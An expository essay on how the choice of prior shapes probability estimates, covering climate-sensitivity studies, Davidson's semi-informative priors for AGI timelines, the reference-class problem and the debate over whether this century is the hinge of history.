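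The choice of prior matters because a single set of measurements is usually imprecise. Suppose a study finds that L is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.7. Under a uniform prior on sensitivity, the chance of more than 6 °C is about 31% with a ceiling of 10 °C, 52% with a ceiling of 20 °C and 70% with a ceiling of 50 °C. The uniform prior on L in the table gives about 9%. The ceiling matters because the study can hardly distinguish 20 °C from 50 °C, which correspond to L values of 0.2 and 0.08. Annan and Hargreaves found the same dependence when they applied these three ceilings to the satellite data.

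### Several lines of evidence

Sherwood and 24 colleagues, including Annan and Hargreaves, reduced the influence of the prior by combining evidence from the processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds, from warming since the nineteenth century, and from ancient climates. The warming since the nineteenth century gave the strongest evidence against low climate sensitivity, and the cold of the last ice age gave the strongest evidence against high sensitivity.

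Combining evidence in this way works only if the errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues illustrate this with thermometers. If a thermometer is off, a second reading from it adds nothing, but a reading from a different kind of instrument helps. They found one serious way the climate evidence might share an error. If carbon dioxide warms the oceans in a different pattern from the one climate models predict, the estimates from cloud processes and from recent warming would both be wrong in the same direction. Allowing for this slightly widened the 90% range from those two sources, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

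Their main calculation used uniform priors on the separate feedbacks. They then repeated it with a prior uniform in sensitivity up to 20 °C, and ran both versions again without the process evidence.

| Prior | Evidence | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on feedbacks | All | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Uniform on sensitivity | All | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Uniform on feedbacks | Without processes | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
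| Uniform on sensitivity | Without processes | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

Under one prior, the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6 °C fell from 70% to below 5% once all the evidence was included. The choice of prior still moves the top of the 90% range by 1 °C, or by 1.7 °C without the process evidence.

Sherwood and colleagues also ran a more demanding check, of what the uniform prior on sensitivity implies about the individual feedbacks. Sensitivity is high only when the feedbacks nearly cancel out. To make high values common, the uniform prior requires the feedbacks to compensate for one another, with a correlation of −0.83 between any one feedback and the sum of the rest. Learning something about ice would then change a person's opinion of clouds, although nobody has evidence of such a link. The prior that Sherwood and colleagues prefer also has an odd implication, because it does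 not exclude an unstable climate in advance, but this does little harm because the Earth's long geological record rules one out.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. According to *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025), the report judged how well each line of evidence supported the range by itself, instead of combining all the evidence in one calculation, and had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C largely because the lines did not all support it.

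### Revisions since 2025

The argument has moved from priors to data. Lewis (2025) defends an estimate he published in 2022, with a median of 2.16 °C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. Sherwood and colleagues' median was 3.1 °C. Lewis uses a different prior, which he calculates from how informative the data would be at each possible value. This change and a correction to the statistics together raised the median slightly, to 3.23 °C. The fall to 2.16 °C came entirely from new figures for quantities such as the heat that carbon dioxide traps, the cold of the last ice age and the effect of clouds. Sherwood had earlier accused Lewis of using evidence selectively, and replied in the open review of Lewis's comment that it contained little new.

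Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, show how much the inputs affect the estimate. Using the same prior and simple model, they get a 90% range of about 1.2 to 3.7 °C from the assessment's ice-age evidence and 2.6 to 4.7 °C from the evidence in another 2020 study, which found a colder ice age. They recommend that future assessments ask experts to state their priors openly, so that others can see where judgement enters the estimate.

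Other recent work has moved the estimate by smaller amounts, in both directions. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used satellite data on the share of ice in clouds to lower the median from 3.2 to 3.0 °C and the likely range to 2.5–3.7 °C. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) showed that accounting for where the ice-age cooling was greatest also lowers the estimate. However, *Just when you thought it couldn’t get worse* (Connor, 2026) reports a preprint by Gergana Gyuleva and colleagues, who think that natural fluctuations have hidden some of the warming and made earlier estimates too low. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) derives a figure near 3 °C from theory. These differences matter for policy,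 but none of them makes it reasonable to expect 10 °C.

### When there is no physical theory

The climate case shows that a rule can exclude a high probability and allow a lower one. Before the satellite data came in, a 70% credence in a climate sensitivity above 6 °C was unreasonable, while 15% was acceptable, though generous. The rule doesn't generally favor low estimates of sensitivity, since it also counts against a 35% credence in a value below 1.5 °C. It compares a credence with other things people know, and they know a lot about climate sensitivity.

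Part of what scientists know about climate sensitivity is a theory that connects it to other quantities. Sensitivity depends on the strength of feedbacks, so a belief about future warming implies beliefs about clouds, ice and ancient temperatures, which scientists can test. A 50% credence in transformative AI within ten years has few such implications. Someone who holds it could add a model that links AI progress to computing power or research spending, but a critic could reject the model without refuting the credence.

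Climate sensitivity also affected past temperatures. No one has measured the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, but Sherwood and colleagues estimate that the changes behind the last ice age cut the Earth's heat supply by about 8.4 watts per square metre, roughly twice the effect of a doubling and in the opposite direction. Because the same physics was at work, the ice age is evidence about a doubling. For an invention that nobody has made, it is much less clear which past events count as evidence, and people who disagree about the invention's probability tend to disagree about that too.

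The researchers who used the uniform prior had chosen it as a neutral convention, so it was easy to give up once somebody had spelled out what it implied. But people who put transformative AI at 50% within ten years usually believe that figure, and calling its implications absurd will not persuade them unless the critic can name something that both sides accept and that the credence contradicts.

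For most unprecedented events, the one relevant fact everyone accepts is that the event has not happened yet. A prior for AGI can at least be tested against the decades of research that failed to produce it, but that record is mainly evidence against priors that made early success likely.

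## Laplace's rule and the chance of AGI by 2036

Researchers founded the field of artificial intelligence at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and building a machine with general intelligence has been one of its central aims since. By the end of 2020, the field had pursued that aim for 64 years without success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to work out what someone could reasonably conclude from that record and very little else.

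Davidson wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It describes an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on how much effort was going into AI research and whether it had produced AGI. AGI here means one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036, and wanted to compare the answer with a forecast for roughly that date that the foundation's chief executive had published in 2016.

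### Laplace's rule of succession

The obvious estimate of the chance of success, past successes divided by past attempts, is zero for anything that has never happened, even after only two or three attempts. Laplace avoided this when he considered someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance, p, of a sunrise, and gave p a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

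To apply this to AGI, we can treat each year since 1956 as a trial with an unknown chance p of producing AGI, where p is drawn at random between 0 and 1. We can model each year by drawing another random number from the same range and counting the year as a success if that number is below p, which happens with probability p. Sixty-four failures in a row then mean that p is the smallest of 65 random numbers. Each of the 65 is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1/65. By the same argument, the chance of 80 failures in a row is 1/81. Given 64 failures by 2020, the chance of 16 more is therefore 1/81 divided by 1/65, or 65/81, which is about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

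Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). We get the same answer if we pretend we saw one success and one failure before the trials began, then divide successes by attempts. Davidson calls these imaginary results virtual successes and virtual failures.

### Why 20% is too high

Davidson gives two reasons for rejecting this use of the rule. One is that it would have been too optimistic in 1956. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years (the chance of ten straight failures is 1/11). Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and someone in 1956 could have known that. This is a prior predictive check, like the one that counted against a uniform prior for climate sensitivity. A prior that starts out too optimistic is still too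 optimistic after 64 failures.

The other reason is that the rule's answers depend on the unit of time, and nothing about AI research makes a year a better unit than a month. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first ten years is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%. Laplace's prior gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so shorter trials make early success more likely.

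This second problem affects the forecast for 2036 much less. Counting in months gives 768 past failures and 192 trials to come, and the probability is still 20%. After many failures, the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of future time to past time. The choice of prior matters more. Jeffreys' prior, another standard way to represent ignorance about p, gives an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years and about 11% by 2036. Two priors that are both meant to be uninformative can therefore give forecasts that differ by nearly a factor of two.

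Davidson also distrusts a common shortcut based on Laplace's rule, the assumption that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The shortcut works only when the time something has already lasted is our main evidence about how long it will go on. It is a poor way to predict how long a month-old building will stand, because we know how long buildings usually last.

### Four inputs

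Davidson keeps Laplace's picture of repeated trials with a constant unknown chance, but lets the user choose four things that the rule fixes arbitrarily.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success given to the first year of effort, before any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.

The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower that chance. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose someone starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. The chance for the next year falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the fall to 1/600 is far too large, because 50 failures wouldn't greatly surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year. The fall to 1/105 seems too small, since it would make sense only for someone who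 already knew almost exactly how hard the problem was. Davidson prefers values between a half and one.

The start date determines how many failures count, and Davidson mostly uses 1956. A trial can be a calendar year, but it can also be an increase in research effort or computing power, and the choice affects the estimate a lot.

### The formula and its ceiling

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI over any future period has a simple formula. After n failures the chance that next year fails too is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance that the following year fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions for m years, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

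chance of success in the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives a forecast of 16/81, or 20%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 16/379, or 4%. The table shows the forecasts for different first-trial probabilities, counting from 1956. Its last column assumes that nobody has built AGI, in Davidson's sense, by the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | In the first 10 years of effort | In the first 100 years of effort | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
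|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

N cannot be less than 1, because no probability is greater than 1. The highest forecast this version of the model allows is therefore m/(n + m). For 2036, seen from the end of 2020, that is 16/80, or 20%, and only someone who had been practically certain of success in 1957 would forecast that much. A 50% forecast requires the future period to be as long as the past one. At the end of 2020, someone counting calendar years from 1956 could not have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving before the 2080s.

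The only way to exceed the ceiling while still counting years from 1956 is to add virtual successes. Three virtual successes and three virtual failures give a 47% chance by 2036. But someone with that prior in 1956 would have put the chance of 64 failures in a row at about one in 5,000. Those failures have since happened, so the prior is hard to defend.

There is no comparable obstacle to a low forecast. A first-trial probability of about 1/1500 gives 1% by 2036. It also implies about a 6% chance of AGI in the first century of research, which is sceptical but not bizarre. Someone who thinks AGI needs several separate breakthroughs can also reach a low number. If three independent ones were still missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three would be 0.8%.

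The formula shows that decades of failed research are a weaker reason for a low forecast than they sound, though people often cite them. Someone with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 would forecast 1.6% for a 16-year period with no failures behind it, and 1.5% after 64 failures, so nearly all of this person's scepticism was there before research began. Davidson concludes in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, that the failure so far tends to keep the forecast for 2036 below 15% but cannot justify one below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have thought from the start that AGI was very hard, or must know something else about AI.

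### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast depends mainly on the first-trial probability, so Davidson used reference classes to limit it. A reference class is a set of past cases that we group with a new case to estimate its probability. Davidson used four, some of which support high values and some low ones.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Forecast for 2036 | Davidson's view of it |
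|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4% and 12% | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 9%, or 4% | Weakly informative |
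| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, makes the case for the class of ambitious technologies. It lists successes such as the atom bomb, the discovery of the main classes of antibiotics, and the path from the first powered flights to the Moon landing. They took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. But Davidson picked these examples because they succeeded, and he left out the many projects that failed. Mainly for this reason, the cautious estimate is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance in the first century of effort. The factor-of-three correction for the missing failures is a guess, since no one has counted them.

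The lower bound of 1/3000 rests on a different argument. Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims within a hundred years. Most experts consider AGI feasible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible in at least one physical system.

Transformative developments are much rarer. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in ten thousand years is one in 5,000 a year, and a first-trial probability of 1/5000 would give a forecast of 0.3% for 2036. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of such a development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Most progress is recent, so most of the chance falls in recent times, which raises the limit to 1/130. The assumption is sensible, but it makes the limit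 almost forty times higher, and two events are hardly enough to confirm it.

Davidson's method can be tested on other ambitious technologies under development. If it works for AGI, it should work for them too, and it would be worrying if it predicted a revolution every few years. Suppose that researchers are working on ten transformative technologies. If all ten projects are new, Laplace's rule predicts that about nine will succeed within a decade. If researchers have already been working on each of them for 64 years, the rule still predicts 1.3 successes in the next decade. A first-trial probability of 1/100 lowers this to about 0.6, and 1/300 to about 0.3. Davidson's own limits are similar. Expecting fewer than half a success per decade keeps the first-trial probability below 1/100, and expecting fewer than a quarter keeps it below 1/300.

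This test clearly rules out Laplace's rule, but the exact limit on the first-trial probability depends on how many successes one expects. Half a success per decade is five per century, which is a lot if each must rival the Industrial Revolution. Someone who expects one per century from the same ten projects would need a first-trial probability of about 1/900, which gives a less than 2% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson gave very little weight to the precise limits, partly because it is hard to make a clean list of comparable technologies.

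The reference class with the best data, notable mathematical conjectures, is the one Davidson trusted least. The research project AI Impacts had studied how long these conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. Events in 2026 have made this figure harder to use. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

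At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, about four in ten conjectures would be solved within 87 years, so one old conjecture being solved is not surprising. A cluster of solutions within a few weeks, however, suggests that this rate describes a period when only people worked on conjectures, and that it changed when the method changed. Someone isolated in 1956 could still have used 1/170 as a starting point, but we can no longer assume that it holds up to 2036, and we have no settled rate to replace it. Using a faster rate from this class to forecast AGI would also be odd, because the speed-up comes from progress in AI, which the model leaves out by design.

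Davidson combined the four classes by judgement instead of a formula, and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with a best guess of 1/300. Counting calendar years from 1956, the best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the range gives 1.5% to 9%.

### A later start and other kinds of trial

The 20% ceiling depends on counting calendar years from 1956, and a later start would raise it. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with about as much computing power as a human brain. The idea is that earlier failures are weak evidence because the hardware was not powerful enough. Starting in 2000 leaves only 20 failures to set against 16 future years, which raises the ceiling to 16/36, or 44%. The later start matters much less when the initial probability is low. At 1/100 the forecast rises from 9% to 12%, and at 1/1000 it stays at 1.5%.

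An earlier start lowers the forecast. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, and every year counts equally, the chance by 2036 is about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson argues that ancient years should count for less because they saw much less technological progress than modern ones. Weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress makes the period from 5000 BC to 1956 worth between 139 and 220 modern years and gives forecasts between 1% and 7%.

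Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, then trials come faster when the field grows faster. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, and this doubled the central forecast to 8%.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson supposed that the count began with $1 of computing in 1956. By 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had used about $4.6 million of computing, and computing had become about a hundred billion times cheaper. Together these changes make nearly 18 factors of ten. Davidson expected 3.3 more by 2036 if the biggest project then spent $100 million, and 6.3 more if it spent $100 billion. Using factors of ten in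 place of years, the ceiling is 3.3/21, or 16%, in the first case and 6.3/24, or 26%, in the second. Counting computation makes a higher forecast possible because so much of its growth was still to come.

This approach gives much higher numbers when the count of failures also starts late. Davidson considers the hypothesis that AGI was impossible until a project used about 10^21 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. GPT-3 used about 300 times that, so only two and a half factors of ten count as failures. If there was also an even chance of success by the time a project used 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, the forecast for 2036 is 13% in the cautious case and 22% in the bold one.

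Davidson's report also includes a bolder hypothesis, an even chance of success by 10^24 operations, about what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. The report combines this only with a start in 1956, which gives 9% to 16%. Davidson considered it aggressive and the hypotheses about the two-week minimum and evolution conservative, so it seemed natural to pair the two conservative ones. But the mathematics also allows us to combine the bolder hypothesis with the late start. The even chance then comes after three factors of ten instead of twenty, and the forecast is 3.3/8.8, or 38%, in the cautious case and 6.3/11.8, or 54%, in the bold one. So the model can produce 50% by 2036 from hypotheses that Davidson considered separately. A critic of 50% would have to argue that the combination is unreasonable, which is a question about brains and computers that can't be settled with the formula.

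### The 8% and the range around it

Davidson's final figure is a weighted average of several versions of the model. The central estimate starts with 30% of the weight on calendar years, 30% on research effort, 30% on computation and 10% on AGI being impossible. Each version then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted that AGI would not be developed by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

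The low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out computation and starts with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible. The high estimate of 18% uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, late start dates and fast growth in spending and research.

If AGI might be impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose someone has a 20% credence that AGI is impossible and otherwise counts years from 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the 64 failures raise the credence in impossibility to 29%, and the forecast for 2036 is 6.3%. With 1/10, they raise it to 67%, and the forecast is 5.9%. The more likely AGI was to have arrived by now if it were possible, the more its absence suggests that it is impossible. The highest possible forecast under these assumptions is about 8%, compared with a ceiling of 20% when no credence is given to impossibility.

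The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is plainly false, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. With two achievements, the 4.2% forecast for calendar years became 5.4%, and with a hundred it became 6.9%. The forecast rose because these versions move probability from the early years, when success was impossible, to later ones. They also assume that we don't know how many achievements are still missing, which is why their forecasts differ from the 0.8% for someone who is sure that three are missing.

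### What the isolated person does not know

The model leaves out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, estimates of how much computation AGI would need (except in the versions based on the brain and evolution), and the opinions of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the report by a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that leaving out current capabilities makes the near-term forecasts too high, since the systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. Davidson made the same point and offered a simple correction. For someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

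Other evidence that the model leaves out could raise the number. Expert surveys at the time gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast when enough computing power would be affordable, and her probabilities were slightly higher than the model's. Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point for weighing such evidence.

The 8% estimate is a surprisingly neutral starting point between the person who says 1% and the person who says 50%. Raising it to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favor of AGI by 2036, and lowering it to 1% takes a ratio of about 9 against. Someone who accepts the 8% and then looks closely at AI could therefore reach either number without extraordinary evidence. The 4% estimate, which uses calendar years alone, is much closer to 1%. Lowering it to 1% takes a ratio of only about 4, while raising it to 50%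 takes a ratio of 24.

The AI results in mathematics are evidence of this kind. They are more probable if AGI is near than if it is a century away, but a system that settles conjectures may still be unable to run a company or bring up a child, two of Davidson's examples of what AI could not do. How much the results should raise our estimate that AGI is near depends on how closely we think skill in mathematics is linked to the other abilities AGI would need.

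### Rule of reason or judgement?

Some of the model's constraints are almost rules. A first-trial probability of 1/2 conflicts with what nearly everyone believes about ambitious research. Applied to ten ambitious technologies, it implies that about five would succeed on the first trial, which is absurd. Anyone who proposes it needs to explain why AGI should have been so much easier than everything else. A first-trial probability of one in a million would imply that a century of serious work on a feasible goal was almost certain to fail, and it is hard to see what could have justified that belief in 1956.

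Between these extremes, Davidson set the limits by judgement. The report describes all four reference-class arguments as fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ from its numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Changing 1/300 by a factor of three gives forecasts for 2036 ranging from under 2% (at 1/900) to 9% (at 1/100). The report's academic reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Those would give much lower numbers, and no formula solves the general problem of choosing between classes.

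Davidson considered the objection that the model would give too high a probability to wild events, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. He replied that such events call for a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and more weight on impossibility. That is fair, but it means that the formula only turns the user's judgement about which events are wild into a forecast.

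Anyone choosing a first-trial probability today also knows that AGI had not been developed by 2020. If that knowledge makes 1/300 seem more natural than 1/50, the failures count twice, once in the choice of the number and again in the update. Davidson's isolated person is meant to prevent this, but it is difficult to ignore what one knows about those sixty years.

The 20% ceiling is the only part of the model that needs no judgement about how hard AGI is. It follows by arithmetic from assuming one virtual success and counting years from 1956, and it rules out a probability of 50% but not 1%. Someone who gives 50% can accept the arithmetic but object to counting every year equally. Ten years in which companies multiply their computing power many times over are not obviously equivalent to ten years in the 1970s, and treating them as equal already favours a lower probability.

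## Whether this century is unusually important, and the choice of a reference class

Davidson had to use judgement to weigh his four reference classes for AGI, and the same difficulty arises outside AI. Any event can be grouped with many classes of past events, and the outcome we want to predict may have been common in one class and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

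Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. Records might show that 90% of 50-year-old Englishmen live that long, but only 60% of people with tuberculosis do. A class defined by more of what we know about Smith fits him better but contains fewer people to count, and a class that fits him exactly contains only him.

Critics often treat the reference class problem as a fatal flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other interpretations of probability face it too. On Laplace's classical view, we have to decide how to divide the possibilities into equally possible cases, as with van Fraassen's cubes. On the logical view, evidence supports a claim to a fixed degree, but the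 degree depends on how we describe the evidence. If probability is a physical tendency of a set-up, we have to say which features belong to the set-up. Subjectivists can avoid the problem by permitting any coherent credence, but then they can't explain why anyone should rely on one credence more than another.

Hájek answered that a probability is always relative to some description. Smith has one chance of survival as a 50-year-old Englishman and another as a man with tuberculosis, and no further fact makes either one his real chance. The insurer still has to decide which chance to use, and Hájek conceded that this part of the problem remains.

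Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that choosing a reference class is a problem. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects certain features of a case and uses a rule to turn them into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who considered other features could have given another figure, and neither would be her true risk. Höltgen judges a method by whether it is calibrated on the cases its user cares about, meaning that its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur.

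An insurer with 1,000 clients could assign each of them a 10% chance of dying, or it could assign 30% to the 200 who are ill and 5% to the other 800. Both methods predict 100 deaths, so both can be right about the total, and the insurer can choose the second if it wants to charge ill people more.

This is convincing for insurers, but it depends on having many predictions to add up. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, and treats Knight's uncertainty as the lack of any trusted prediction method. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly concludes that making many predictions at once eases the problem but cannot solve it for an individual case. The first arrival of transformative AI is a single event, so Höltgen's solution helps little with it.

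### A randomly chosen century

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", because we will soon have the power either to destroy ourselves or to spread through the galaxy. Some people who think AI will soon surpass humans hold a more specific version of this view, that whoever controls the first such system, or the system itself, will determine how the rest of the future goes. Anyone who believes this and gives such an AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years must also think there is about a 50% chance that we live at the hinge of history.

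The philosopher William MacAskill argued that this should make us suspicious. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, called a time influential if someone who cares about the long-run future could expect to do a lot of good by spending resources then, instead of saving them for later. Only one century can be the most influential. If civilisation lasts n centuries and we have no reason to single out our own,

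chance that this century is the most influential = 1/n

MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. Its expected future is then at least a million centuries, which gives a prior of 1 in a million that this century is the most influential. Counting only the first tenth of those centuries, because later ones have less future left to influence, raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

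Moving from there to a credence of 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments that we live at the hinge of history are informal and concern future technologies, so MacAskill doubted that they could be thousands of times as strong as the evidence from a good trial.

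MacAskill also estimated the ratio directly. People alive during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars could have found good evidence that theirs was the decisive time. If even one of the last hundred centuries looked decisive to the people in it, then seeming to live at the hinge is at most 100 times more probable if we do than if we don't. That raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

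MacAskill argued that the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" as well as improbable, meaning that there is a plausible rival explanation for what we see. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe it when we see it. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. For the hinge of history, the rival explanation is bad reasoning. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want others to take extinction seriously have a motive to overrate the danger.

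*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a later version, counts people instead of centuries. The chance that a person is among the m most influential of n people is m/n, just as a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and raising that to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million.

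This rules out a 50% credence in living at the hinge unless the evidence is extremely strong, but a 1% credence is nearly as hard to justify. Starting from a prior of 1 in 100 million, someone needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach 1%.

### Ord's prior and MacAskill's objections

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of prior, and that the prior it uses is wrong. Some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or some group permanently locks in its values, that cannot happen again in a later century, so such an event is more likely to happen in an early century than a late one.

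Ord's model gives every century the same unknown chance of a decisive event, so after n centuries without one, Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next century at 1/(n + 2). Jeffreys' prior, which Ord prefers, gives 1/(2n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this one is about 1 in 2,000 on Laplace's prior and 1 in 4,000 on Jeffreys'. Ord also thinks we should measure history in human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so this century counts as roughly a twentieth of history so far, and the chance rises to about 5% on Laplace's prior and 2.5% on Jeffreys'.

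MacAskill objected that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors. The probabilities also need not add up to 1. If only three people will ever live, the rule gives the first, second and third chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. The forecast also depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution.

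Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. This is a fair distinction, which another commenter explained by comparing the first year in which anyone is called Steve with the year that has the most Steves. The first occurrence of something should tend to come early, but there is no such reason to expect its peak to. Ord's prior is about the first decisive event, while MacAskill's is about the most influential century. The two would be roughly equivalent only if a decisive event almost always made its century the most influential.

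MacAskill also objected that the rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of any values at all, of Kantian values and of fascist values. These cannot all be equally likely, because the first includes the other two. Ord agreed that this was a difficulty and proposed that the user first decide how long each kind of event would take to become 50% likely. Laplace's rule would then only lower the chance as time passes without the event. The user's choice of that time is close to Davidson's first-trial probability, which the user also has to supply.

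Both priors do badly on the check that counted against a uniform prior for climate sensitivity. A commenter noted that MacAskill's kind of prior would have given far too little credence to people reaching the Moon within humanity's first million years, and Ord's too little to it taking as long as it did. Laplace's rule fails here as it did for AGI, because someone using it when our species was new would have been almost sure of a decisive event within a thousand years.

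### An unknown number of centuries

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticised a different step. If n centuries remain, counting this one, and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is 1/n. We don't know n, so we have to average over the possibilities, and we should average 1/n rather than n. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million more will follow. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the average of 1/n is just over 10%. Averaging n first gives about 900,000 remaining centuries, and so a chance of only 1 in 900,000.

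MacAskill can reply that his claim is only that we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will go on to have an astronomical number of people, so the case in which we die out doesn't count in its favour. Mogensen thinks this is a different claim from the one Parfit and others make. They call the present a hinge because we might not survive it. On MacAskill's wording, someone who knew we were at the hinge would already know that we survive, and so would have no reason to try to prevent extinction.

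Mogensen seems right about what people mean, but his correction doesn't establish a high prior, because the resulting 10% is just the assumed 10% chance of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 10,000 will get a prior of about 1 in 10,000, and the argument about randomly chosen centuries has no bearing on who is right about extinction.

### Signs that the period is unusual

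Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation that published Davidson's report, took up the same dispute from the other side. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) suggested that when people find a claim too wild to believe, there is usually some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. A founder may have good arguments that a start-up will be the next Google, but hardly any start-ups become Google, so the founder has to explain what makes this one different.

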